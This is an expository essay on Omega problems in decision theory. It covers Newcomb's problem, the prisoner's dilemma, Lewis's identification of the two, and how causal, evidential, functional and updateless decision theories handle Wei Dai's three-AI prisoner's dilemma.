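# Omega problems and cooperation between agents whose choices are correlated

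## Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and the theories they divide

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Omega problems test such theories by imagining a highly reliable predictor, usually called Omega, that sets up a choice according to what it expects the agent to do. The choice will almost certainly match the prediction, but the agent chooses too late to affect it. Similarly, two agents who think alike may each expect the other to choose as it does, although neither can influence the other. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives an agent a reason to cooperate. In 2009 Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, posed the question in an especially awkward form, with a game in which Omega supplies two of the three agents. His game draws on two older puzzles, Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

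### Newcomb's problem

You face a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice and set the contents of box B. It put the million there if it expected you to take only box B, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both or to decide by a coin toss. You know all of this when you choose.

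| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| You take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960 but never published it. According to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010), he would have taken one box himself, reasoning "why fight a God-like being?" Benford had worked with Newcomb. The philosopher Robert Nozick learned of the problem at a party through Martin Kruskal, a friend of both men, and Nozick's 1969 essay introduced it to other philosophers. Martin Gardner described it in his *Scientific American* column in 1973. His follow-up column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, consists mostly of Nozick's comments on readers' letters. Gardner reported there that of the first 148 readers who sent a solution, 89 favored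 one box, 37 favored both, and the rest proposed some form of cheating or held that the case was impossible.

Nozick called his predictor "the Being". The name Omega comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher in artificial intelligence. In his 2008 essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a superintelligence called Omega arrives from another galaxy, sets down the two boxes and flies off. Omega has played the game 100 times before and has been right every time. Writers now use the name for both perfect and nearly perfect predictors in many other puzzles.

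Two-boxers argue from dominance. One act dominates another if it has a better outcome in every possible state of the world. Box B is already either full or empty. If it is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000; if it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way, taking both yields $1,000 more, and nothing you do now will change what is in Box B.

One-boxers argue from conditional expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability given that you perform the act. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice people make, those who take only box B will average $990,000 and those who take both will average $11,000.

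The predictor need not be anywhere near that good. Let *c* be the probability that it is right, again the same for both choices. The two expected values are:

- only box B: 1,000,000*c*
- both boxes: 1,000*c* + 1,001,000(1 − *c*) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*c*

The first is larger when 2,000,000*c* exceeds 1,001,000, which is to say when *c* is above 0.5005. In general, with *a* dollars in the visible box and *b* dollars at stake in the hidden one, the threshold is (1 + *a*/*b*)/2. (This takes the value of money to be proportional to its amount. If a second half-million is worth less to you than the first, the threshold rises somewhat.)

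A predictor's overall record does not show that it is equally accurate for both choices. MathWorld's *Newcomb's Paradox* points out that the argument needs its accuracy for each choice separately. According to a remark in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), someone who always predicted one-boxing would have been right about more than 70 percent of Gardner's readers. But such a predictor fills box B for everyone, so a two-boxer gets $1,001,000 and a one-boxer gets $1,000,000. The argument for one-boxing depends on how much the prediction varies with the choice, and here it does not vary at all. The predictor is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so its average accuracy across the two choices is 0.5, just under the threshold.

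Both arguments use the same four payoffs. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, trace the conflict to how each side divides up the possible states of the world, a choice that arithmetic alone can't settle. If the columns of the table are "box B is full" and "box B is empty", as above, two-boxing dominates. If the columns are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", neither act dominates, so the decision depends on the probabilities, which favor one-boxing.

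Nozick defended the first way with a parallel case. A man knows that one of two men is his father, but not which. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene responsible also inclines its carriers toward scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he takes up baseball because choosing the academic life would be evidence that he carries the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the son's choice of career cannot change who his father is. In his view, dominance fails only where an act influences the state of the world, not where it only changes our estimate of that state. But he cautioned that whatever makes one case clear and another puzzling might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who offers an easy case as a guide to a hard one must explain why the hard one is hard.

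Nozick himself never fully settled on an answer. Slate recounts that he began as a lukewarm two-boxer and by the 1990s gave both arguments some weight. His reason was that almost nobody trusts either argument completely. Even firm two-boxers will leave box A behind if it holds only $1, and nearly all one-boxers will take it if it holds $900,000.

Wolpert and Benford describe the disagreement in terms of probability. The one-boxer treats the chance of each prediction given each choice as fixed, and the choice as free. The two-boxer treats the unconditional chance of each prediction as fixed, and the choice as free whatever the prediction was. They proved that, for almost any level of accuracy, the two sets of assumptions cannot both hold in the same game. They offer this as a resolution of the paradox, but it is probably better seen as a precise statement of the dispute. A person standing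 in front of the boxes still has to decide which quantity to hold fixed, and the main theories of rational choice give different answers.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the exact copy

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the second puzzle at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker gave it its name and story. Two prisoners sit in separate cells. Each may stay silent, which counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, or confess, which counts as defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the game by the order of its four payoffs: the reward for defecting alone is the highest, then comes mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and last the payoff for cooperating alone. With the numbers 6, 5, 1 and 0 the game looks like this, your payoff standing first in each pair:

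| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| You defect | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection dominates because a player who defects gets 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The same is true for the other player, so two players who follow dominance get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither player could gain by changing its own move alone. The players meet once and cannot communicate, so neither can expect to be rewarded or punished later for its move. Sympathy makes no difference either, if the numbers already include everything the players care about.

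Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes such a case, in which two players choose in separate rooms and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. Barring some malfunction, they will make the same move. Either both cooperate and get 5 each, or both defect and get 1 each, which looks like an excellent reason to cooperate. Advocates of defection reply that your move has no effect on what happens in the other room, and that you gain 1 by defecting whether the copy cooperates or defects.

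The two sides agree about what will happen. A convinced defector expects the copy to defect too, just as a convinced two-boxer expects to find box B empty. Some of Gardner's correspondents thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor, and Nozick had to explain that they were not. A two-boxer expects to end up with $1,000 and believes he would have had nothing if he had taken only box B.

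### Lewis's argument that the two problems are one

The likeness between the puzzles is not an accident of presentation. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that a prisoner's dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. He first restates the dilemma in money. Each prisoner may take a visible $1,000. A prisoner who declines it gets nothing for declining, but his partner receives $1,000,000. Three statements then sum up my position as one of the prisoners:

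1. I am offered a thousand, which I can take or leave.
2. I may also get a million, and nothing I do now has any effect on whether I get it.
3. I get the million if and only if you do not take your thousand.

Newcomb's problem keeps the first and second statements but replaces the third with the statement that I get the million if and only if someone *predicts* that I do not take my thousand. The visible thousand corresponds to box A, the million that depends on my partner to the contents of box B, and my partner's choice to the prediction.

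Lewis argues that another person's choice can take the place of the prediction, once we remove the features of Newcomb's problem that he regards as inessential. The prediction need not come before the choice. Newcomb put it in the past to guarantee that the choice could not affect it, but a later prediction would serve as well if something else guaranteed this. Nor does anybody have to believe anything about me. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose result *could* justify a prediction, such as a computer wired to the machine that fills the box. The best such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of me in a replica of my situation and seeing what it does. Replicas range from an atom-for-atom duplicate to a rough likeness, and the most readily available one is another person in the same predicament, who in a prisoner's dilemma is my partner.

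The replica only has to be roughly like me, because the threshold is low. Lewis averages the probability that the replica matches me given that I take the thousand and the probability that it matches me given that I decline. The two arguments conflict when this average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. This threshold is again 0.5005. Below it, everyone agrees that one should take the thousand.

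The dilemma with payoffs 5, 0, 6 and 1 fits the scheme exactly. Defecting can be treated as taking 1 for yourself, and cooperating as giving 5 to the other player. Two cooperators then get 5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 1 + 5 = 6 while the cooperator gets nothing. In the matching Newcomb problem, box A holds 1, box B holds 5 or nothing, *r* is one-fifth, and the threshold is 0.6.

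Lewis drew two morals. The first was that people who decline the thousand because one-boxers tend to get rich hold the same view as people who cooperate because cooperators tend to have cooperative partners. Lewis rejected that view in both cases. He would take the thousand however reliable the predictor, and defect however alike the partners. With the second, he answered people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too far-fetched to teach anything. Prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life, and if Lewis is right that they are Newcomb problems, then Newcomb problems are common too, at least where the players are alike enough for the two arguments to conflict.

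The best-known objection comes from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who argued in 2013 that a game cannot be both a prisoner's dilemma and a Newcomb problem. In his view, a prisoner's dilemma counts as a Newcomb problem only if the players are highly confident that they will act as replicas of each other. But players with that confidence cannot take seriously the two outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects. This leaves them with a choice between two outcomes, while a prisoner's dilemma requires four.

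Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, answers that the first premise misreads the argument, which doesn't require high confidence. If confidence of 0.5005 is enough, all four outcomes remain real possibilities. This seems right as a defense of the general thesis, but it helps less with the exact copy, where the players are almost certain to match. Badici calls the incompatibility questionable in that case but doesn't argue the point. A defender of Lewis can add that the dominance argument depends on what *would* happen under each pair of moves, which a table can record even for pairs nobody expects. Lewis plainly thought so, since he was ready to defect against a partner he was certain would choose as he did.

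Bermúdez later added that a prisoner's dilemma is a strategic problem, in which each player's best move may depend on what other rational players do, whereas the chooser in Newcomb's problem faces a fixed environment. He said the predictor has no preferences among the outcomes and does not really choose. Badici replies that the predictor could have predicted otherwise and presumably prefers to be right. But Lewis allowed the predictor to be an automatic device with no preferences, which weakens this reply. A simpler reply may be that the identity holds between what *one* prisoner faces and what Newcomb's chooser faces. For that prisoner, the other's move is a fact that he does not know and cannot change.

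An earlier critic, J. Howard Sobel, argued more narrowly that two agents' moves can be likely to match without creating a Newcomb problem. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that you will defect and, on separate grounds, 99 percent sure that a stranger will. You can then be about 98 percent sure that your moves will match. Yet if you surprised yourself by cooperating, you would have no reason to revise your opinion of the stranger. Badici accepts the example but denies that it hurts Lewis, because Lewis requires a good replica to reason similarly, not just to be likely to make the same final move. On any theory, then, expecting another agent to make the same move as you is not enough reason to cooperate, because the other agent's move must also depend in some way on yours.

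### Three kinds of dependence and four theories

"Depend" can mean at least three things, and Yudkowsky and Soares use pocket calculators to tell them apart. A scribe in Paris watches a calculator and writes down the number it displays. The display *causes* what she writes, and a different display would have led her to write a different number.

In other cases one fact is *evidence* for another although neither influences the other. In Nozick's example, the son's choice of career is evidence about his genes but does not change them. The gene is a common cause of the scholarly bent and the disease.

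The third possibility is that two events are *outputs of the same computation*. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both display 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but their displays match because both depend on what the sum is. This link is also called logical correlation. You are linked in this way to an exact copy of yourself, and to a predictor who runs an accurate model of your reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares use the wider term "subjunctive dependence", which also covers ordinary causal dependence.

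These kinds of link overlap. The scribe's note is evidence of what the calculator displayed, and one calculator's answer is evidence of the other's. The theories allow for all these links but differ over which linked facts an agent should let vary with its choice when it compares its options.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, treating whatever the act cannot causally affect as fixed. Such an agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma.

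Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome, given that the agent performs it. The agent therefore treats the act as evidence even about things it cannot influence. In its standard form, EDT leads to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. It also leads to cooperation with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma.

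Under functional decision theory (FDT), the later version of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is computed. The agent also takes one box and cooperates with a copy of itself, but, like a CDT agent, it ignores merely statistical links when choosing, such as the one between a career and a gene.

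Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the policy, a mapping from observations to acts, that looks best before it takes any observation into account. Wei Dai first set out the theory in a 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In McAllister's formal statement (*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, 2011), the agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and picks the best. When it receives an input, it returns the output that the chosen mapping assigns.

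## How an Omega problem is built, and the game with three agents

In most everyday choices, the four theories recommend the same action. An Omega problem separates them by making something the agent wants depend on a prediction. An author has to decide what Omega predicts, what it bases the prediction on, what it does with the prediction, and how much of this the agent knows. Changing any one of these can change which theories agree.

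### The parts of the problem

In Newcomb's problem, Omega predicts an act: whether you will take one box or two. It could instead predict a policy, which covers what you would do in situations that may never arise, or inspect the program that produces your choices. Rewarding agents for their programs can seem unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor that rewards only agents who always pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and punishes everyone else. Winning in that case wouldn't show that choosing alphabetically is a good way to decide. They hold that Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor responds only to which boxes you will take, not to how you decide. A problem is *decision-determined* if its payoffs depend on what the agent decides, or would decide, and not on how it reaches the decision. Comparing theories by their winnings makes little sense outside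 this class, since anyone can design a problem to favor a particular procedure.

The right choice can also differ between two predictors that are equally accurate but use different methods. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor built today could meet the low threshold of 0.5005 by using statistical patterns in people's age, grades, place of birth and so on. He thinks it is rational to take both boxes in that case. But he argues that a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of the mind, in which consciousness depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious too, and you could not tell whether you were the person or the simulation. If you were the simulation, your choice would *cause* Omega to fill box B or leave it empty, so Neal concludes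 that even CDT then recommends taking only box B.

FDT's answer also changes with Omega's method, but at a different point. Yudkowsky and Soares let the predictor use a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, so long as the result depends on how the agent decides. A predictor that goes by place of birth doesn't model the agent's decision, so an FDT agent should treat its forecasts like the link between a gene and a career, and take both boxes. An EDT agent takes only box B whichever method Omega uses, provided that Omega is still accurate given everything the agent knows about itself.

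Neal makes that proviso an explicit condition of the problem, requiring that nothing you know while deliberating should change your estimate of how likely the predictor is to be right about each choice. Suppose you learn that the predictor looks only at age and expects everyone under forty to take one box. If you are thirty, you know that box B is full and that the predictor's general record doesn't apply to you, so an EDT agent in your position takes both boxes as well.

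Finally, Omega has to act on its prediction by filling the box or leaving it empty before the agent deliberates, and must not change it afterwards. Neal insists that the agent must then have ample time to think, because earlier thinking might influence the prediction in the ordinary causal way, and then CDT and EDT need not disagree. He therefore rejects a proposal to build a predictor from brain recordings, which can detect a decision about 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it, because that is too little time to consider an argument. He also requires that nobody take later rounds into account when choosing, which probably means that nobody plays twice.

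### Transparent boxes

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a version in which both boxes are transparent. Omega puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicts that you would take only box B *upon seeing it full*. You see the $1,000,000 in box B and $1,000 in the other box, and must decide whether to leave the $1,000 behind.

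CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes. Your choice cannot affect the contents of box B, and it is no longer evidence about them, because you can see them. FDT and UDT recommend leaving the thousand, because an agent disposed to take both boxes will seldom see a full box B. If Omega is right 99 percent of the time, such an agent averages $11,000, while an agent disposed to take only a full box B, and to take the thousand when box B is empty, averages $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a CDT or EDT agent would bind itself to leave the thousand if it could do so before Omega made the prediction. Without that chance, it takes both boxes.

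The transparent box tests whether an agent should reason from what it has seen, while the opaque box tests whether it should count logical links as well as causal ones. MacDermott and colleagues separate two features of FDT. The agent counts logical links as well as physical ones, and it chooses a rule for all observations without first updating on the one it has made. Only the second feature matters here, because a version of CDT that chose its rule in this way would also leave the thousand, and a version of FDT that updated first would take it.

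The words "upon seeing it full" keep the problem consistent. Suppose instead that Omega predicted whether an agent would take only box B, and filled the box only if so. An agent could then adopt the rule "take only box B if it is empty, and both boxes if it is full". Any prediction about this agent would be false, so no predictor could be reliable. One earlier remedy was to forbid such rules. The ban is unnecessary if Omega predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full box. Omega correctly predicts that this agent would take both boxes, so it leaves box B empty, and the agent takes only the empty box.

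The predictor can be much worse than 99 percent here too. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives it a general accuracy, which we can call *c* as before. The two dispositions then have these average payoffs:

- leave the thousand if box B is full: 1,000,000*c* + 1,000(1 − *c*)
- take both boxes regardless: 1,000*c* + 1,001,000(1 − *c*)

The first is larger when *c* is above about 0.50025. This threshold is slightly lower than the one for the opaque box, because an agent who sees that box B is empty can take the thousand.

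### A predictor that makes mistakes

The other variant keeps box B opaque but gives Omega a known error rate. In *Cheating Omega*, an essay on Newcomb's problem, Omega makes a prediction, then rolls a hundred-sided die and reverses the prediction if one particular number comes up. This makes it right 99 percent of the time about both kinds of chooser. If Omega instead reverses 49.9 percent of its predictions, taking only box B is still worth slightly more on average, at $501,000 against $500,000. If Omega decides by tossing a coin, taking only box B is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. EDT, FDT and UDT then recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does at every error rate, because the error rate doesn't affect what the choice causes.

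| | CDT | EDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box B opaque, Omega right 99% of the time | both boxes | only box B | only box B |
| Box B opaque, Omega right 50.1% of the time | both boxes | only box B | only box B |
| Box B opaque, Omega tosses a coin | both boxes | both boxes | both boxes |
| Box B transparent and full, Omega right 99% of the time | both boxes | both boxes | only box B |

(The table assumes that Omega works from a model of the agent's reasoning, and that the agent does not suspect it is the simulation.)

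The "cheating" of the title is a trick against an Omega that predicts whatever you are most likely to do. You toss two quantum coins and take both boxes only if both come up tails. Omega cannot foresee the tosses, so it predicts that you will take one box and fills box B. You then average $1,000,250, which is $250 more than you would get by always taking one box. Raising the chance of taking both boxes to just under one half would increase the gain to nearly $500. Nozick had already ruled out this trick by specifying that the predictor leaves box B empty for anyone it expects to randomize. Without that rule, you could use a coin to gain extra money even from an Omega that predicted your reasoning perfectly.

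### Wei Dai's game

On 19 August 2009, in a comment on Yudkowsky's outline of timeless decision theory, Wei Dai proposed a game in which Omega fills no boxes. It hosts a prisoner's dilemma and leaves the predicting to two of the players. The rules are:

1. Omega has built two AIs that run TDT. One wants as many paperclips as possible and the other as many staples. Neither can modify itself.
2. You design a third AI and submit it, knowing the design of Omega's two.
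3. Before play starts, Omega gives its two AIs the source code of yours.
4. Omega draws two of the three at random. They play a single prisoner's dilemma, and neither knows which of the other two it is facing.

The payoffs are the same as before: 5 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 6 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. The game lasts one round. Which AI should you submit?

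Each rule excludes an easy solution. The paperclip and staple maximizers do not care about each other's success, so they cannot be cooperating out of goodwill. They cannot modify themselves, so they cannot become different agents in response to your submission. They can read your code, which lets them work out what your agent will do. This also removes one dispute among the theories, because your submission *causes* their response to it. Dai therefore held that you should weigh the consequences of a submission in the same way whether you follow CDT or TDT. Because the maximizers play blind, they cannot treat your agent as a special case. If they could recognize a defector, they would defect against it and cooperate with each other.

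A reader of Dai's comment objected that this breaks the secrecy of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player must commit before learning the other's move. But no player observes another's move here. Omega's agents infer what your agent would do from its code, much as Newcomb's predictor infers what you will do, and they still don't know whether they are playing against your agent.

### The arithmetic

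Suppose you send an agent that runs CDT, which will defect. (A program consisting of the single instruction "defect" would serve equally well.) Now take the position of the paperclip maximizer, when Omega has drawn it to play. Its opponent is equally likely to be the staple maximizer or your defector. The staple maximizer runs the same decision procedure and faces the same payoffs, counted in staples, so the paperclip maximizer expects it to make the same move. Its options are:

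- cooperate: ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5
- defect: ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1

It cooperates, and so does the staple maximizer. Your agent always faces one of these two, so it gets 6 every time Omega draws it.

If you instead send an agent running TDT, all three agents reason alike. Each compares getting 5 if they all cooperate with getting 1 if they all defect, so each cooperates and your agent gets 5.

| | You send a defector | You send a TDT agent |
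|---|---|---|
| Omega's agents | cooperate | cooperate |
| Your agent's payoff when drawn | 6 | 5 |
| Average payoff of each of Omega's agents when drawn | 2.5 | 5 |
| Average total for the two players drawn | 7.33 | 10 |

Omega's agents average 2.5 because they get 5 when they meet each other and 0 when they meet yours. Each agent sits out a third of the time. If sitting out counts as 0, sending a defector raises your agent's average from 3.33 to 4 and lowers that of each of Omega's agents from 3.33 to 1.67. Your agent gains two-thirds of a point, while Omega's two agents lose three and a third in total. But you don't care about paperclips or staples, so the defector is the better agent to send by your own values.

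An agent that always cooperated would do no better than the TDT agent. Omega's agents would expect 5 from cooperating and 3.5 from defecting (the average of 1 against each other and 6 against your agent), so they would cooperate and everyone would get 5.

### When cooperating pays

Omega's agents put up with a good deal. To see how much, let *p* be the share of possible opponents who will choose as I do, and suppose that the rest always defect. If I cooperate, I expect 5*p* + 0(1 − *p*). If I defect, everyone defects and I get 1. Cooperating pays when

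*p* > (1 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 1/5.

In Dai's game *p* is one-half, well above this threshold. Omega's two agents would still cooperate if the pool had three defectors instead of one, and would be indifferent if it had four. *99LDT x 1CDT Oneshot PD Tournament as Arguable Counterexample* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a version with 99 cooperators and one defector, in which *p* is 98/99.

The payoff of 6 does not appear in the condition because an agent that reasons this way never expects to defect alone. Agents that think like it would defect too, and the others defect anyway. If Dai had set the payoff for defecting alone at 600 instead of 6, Omega's agents would still cooperate, and your defector would get 600.

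With these payoffs, the same threshold holds even if some of the other opponents cooperate, as long as their moves do not vary with mine. Cooperating loses me 1 whatever my opponent does and gains me 5 if my opponent's move varies with mine, so the net gain is 5*p* − 1. Requiring this to be positive is equivalent to Lewis's condition, which for these payoffs was an average chance of a match above 0.6. When *p* is one-fifth, the net gain is zero and the average is 0.6. One of Omega's agents matches its opponent half the time if it cooperates and always if it defects, an average of 0.75.

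This reasoning assumes that the other TDT agent's move should vary with mine when I compare my options. A CDT agent in my position would hold the staple maximizer's move fixed and defect, whatever the value of *p*. If both of Omega's agents reasoned that way, your agent could get at most 1. The defector can get 6 only because the other two agents reason differently from it.

### Why the result is puzzling

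Much of the case for TDT and its successors is that their followers get better results. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem tend to leave rich, and Yudkowsky and Soares recommend FDT on the ground that its followers gain more than followers of CDT or EDT across a range of such dilemmas. In Dai's game, however, a CDT agent gets 6 where a TDT agent would have got 5, at the expense of two TDT agents. CDT therefore seems to do better in this game by the standard used to support TDT.

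The game also raises a problem for people who already accept TDT. The submitter, who designs the agent and enters it, need not reason the same way as the agent that plays. By the arithmetic above, sending a TDT agent leads to 5 and sending a defector leads to 6, so a submitter who follows TDT should apparently send an agent that doesn't. Yudkowsky had claimed that, in problems where the payoff depends on the type of decision and not on the exact algorithm behind it, TDT was *reflectively consistent*, meaning that an agent running it would see no reason to replace it. Dai offered the game as a counterexample. He added that if you had to play in person and could rewrite yourself first, then with enough at stake you would turn yourself into something that defects. Omega's agents cannot rewrite themselves, so rewriting yourself would not imply that they do the same.

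It is not obvious whether the game falls within the class Yudkowsky had in mind. Defecting appears to earn a CDT agent 6 but a TDT agent only 1, because a TDT agent reasons that if it defected, Omega's agents would defect as well. On this reasoning, the payoff depends on which program makes the move, so the problem is not decision-determined. A CDT agent would reason that Omega's agents will cooperate regardless and that either program would get 6 by defecting, so the TDT agent does worse because of its own choice. The two agents thus disagree about whether the game is fair as well as how to play it. Dai, who later called the problem 2TDT-1CDT, still listed it among the unsolved puzzles of decision theory in his 2023 post *UDT Shows That Decision Theory Is More Puzzling Than Ever*.

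## The causal view: defect, and send an agent that defects

On the causal view, you should send a defector to Dai's game, and Omega's two agents make a mistake by cooperating. Both judgments follow from a rule about which probabilities an agent may use to compare its options.

### The rule and the dominance argument

CDT and EDT both score an act by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, but they weight the outcomes differently. Let *K* be a full description of the things you cannot influence, including how the results you care about depend causally on your act. Let *u*(*a*, *K*) be the value of doing act *a* when *K* is true. The two scores, each summed over every possible *K*, are:

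- CDT: *U*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*K*) × *u*(*a*, *K*)
- EDT: *V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*K* given *a*) × *u*(*a*, *K*)

If an act is evidence about *K*, the weights in the second formula change from one act to another, while those in the first stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the idea to a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to Lewis. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978, and Lewis introduced the formula with *K* in 1981. Gibbard and Harper described *V* as measuring how welcome the news of an act would be, and *U* as measuring how well the act promotes the agent's goals.

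For a player in the prisoner's dilemma, the dominance argument has four premises:

1. The other player either cooperates or defects.
2. Nothing I do can affect which.
3. Either way, defecting pays me 1 more.
4. If one act is better in every possible state, and I cannot affect which state holds, I should choose that act.

The second premise is essential. The encyclopedia gives the example of a student who reasons that he should not study, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. His argument has the same form, but it fails because studying affects whether he passes. Two prisoners in separate cells have no such influence on each other. An evidential theorist can accept the first three premises and reject the fourth, arguing that the act must also not be *evidence* about the state.

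In Newcomb's problem, let *q* be the probability that box B is full. Taking only box B is worth 1,000,000*q*, and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* calls this probability a mere placeholder, because a causal theorist can settle the problem without estimating it. The labels on the table's columns don't matter either. If they are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", a CDT agent asks how likely the predictor would be to be right *if* the agent took a given option. For one box the answer is *q*, and for both it is 1 − *q*. Taking both is then worth 1,000(1 − *q*) + 1,001,000*q*, the same total as before.

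Suppose a CDT player faces an exact copy of itself, and let *q* be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 5*q*, and defecting is worth 6*q* + (1 − *q*), or 5*q* + 1. The player expects the copy to defect too, so it compares 0 for cooperating with 1 for defecting.

The same calculation applies to Dai's game, with *q* as the chance that an unknown opponent cooperates. When the paperclip maximizer reasons that if it cooperates, the staple maximizer will too, a causal theorist objects that it is treating the other agent's move as something it can choose.

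### Why the submitter's choice is different

The situation is different when you submit an agent, because Omega's agents read your code and may respond to it. Your choice of code can therefore affect whether they cooperate or defect, so the dominance argument does not apply. Your *K* has to describe how they would respond to each program you might send.

By the earlier arithmetic, sending a defector yields 6 and sending a TDT agent yields 5, so CDT recommends the defector. But if Omega's agents would defect after reading a defector's code and cooperate after reading a TDT agent's, a submitter who follows CDT would send the TDT agent and get 5 instead of 1. A *player* who follows CDT defects in both versions of the game.

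### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers commonly taunt two-boxers by asking why, if they're so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answered that two-boxers never had the choice of getting a million, because there was no million in the box when they chose. In his words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational." He quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that if a good enough predictor chooses to reward irrationality, rational people will do worse.

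Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the reply as a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Their predictor is right 90 percent of the time, so one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Chloe reminds Erica of Fred, who played an earlier game with transparent boxes. Fred saw a million in one box and left the $1,000 in the other. Erica's own million-dollar box was empty in that game, so Fred ended up richer than she did, but she agrees that he chose badly. She explains that Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice, whereas she and Chloe faced the same one.

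Chloe answers that a fair comparison must also give both players the same opportunities. A two-boxer can expect to find box B full 10 percent of the time. If box B were full that often over many games, one-boxing would average $100,000 and two-boxing $101,000. With any other share of full boxes, two-boxing would still be ahead by $1,000. This comparison is fair only if the contents of the box count as part of the player's luck, which one-boxers dispute. The example of Fred works only against people who share Erica's opinion of him, and FDT and UDT recommend doing what he did.

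Lewis did not think that his reply should persuade a one-boxer. He asked whether both sides could at least agree that a predictor can reward irrationality. To test this, he imagined that the predictor changes sides and announces that it will leave a million for anyone it expects to choose irrationally by the one-boxer's standard. But once you know that a choice is a sign of a million, that standard makes the choice rational, so the announcement contradicts itself. One-boxers can therefore consistently hold that nobody ever gets rich by a choice they knew to be irrational, and that the two-boxers' poverty is a sign of error. Lewis called the result a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* (Bales, 2018) also concludes that the argument from riches does not settle the debate.

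His reply also limits what causal theorists can make of Dai's game, where the defector gets 6 partly because it only ever meets cooperators.

### A warning before the prediction

Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that Omega will examine it on Tuesday and offer it the boxes on Wednesday. If the agent can change itself on Monday into one that takes only box B, it should, because the change will *cause* Omega to fill the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, note that the agent would even pay for this change. With a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, the change raises the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so an agent that values money linearly would pay up to $979,000. If the agent is still running CDT on Wednesday, it takes both boxes.

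The causal theorist concedes that one-boxing is a good disposition to have, and that someone who could have acquired it in time and didn't has prepared badly. The encyclopedia's account separates this from the question of what to do once the box is in front of you, when two-boxing may be the best choice even if it shows poor preparation. Wolfgang Schwarz, who defends a version of CDT, gives a reason for keeping the two questions apart in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (2021). You control only your present act, so you should treat your later acts like those of another person. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. Similarly, the best plan for a week may include an act that is not the best one when its day comes.

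By Yudkowsky's standard of reflective consistency, this is a flaw in CDT, because an agent following CDT would choose to replace it. The replacement also one-boxes in fewer cases than a theory like FDT would. An agent that rewrites itself on Monday has a causal reason to one-box only if Omega's prediction depends on what the agent is like after the change. If Omega examined the agent on Sunday, the rewrite cannot affect whether the box is full, and the new agent should still take both boxes.

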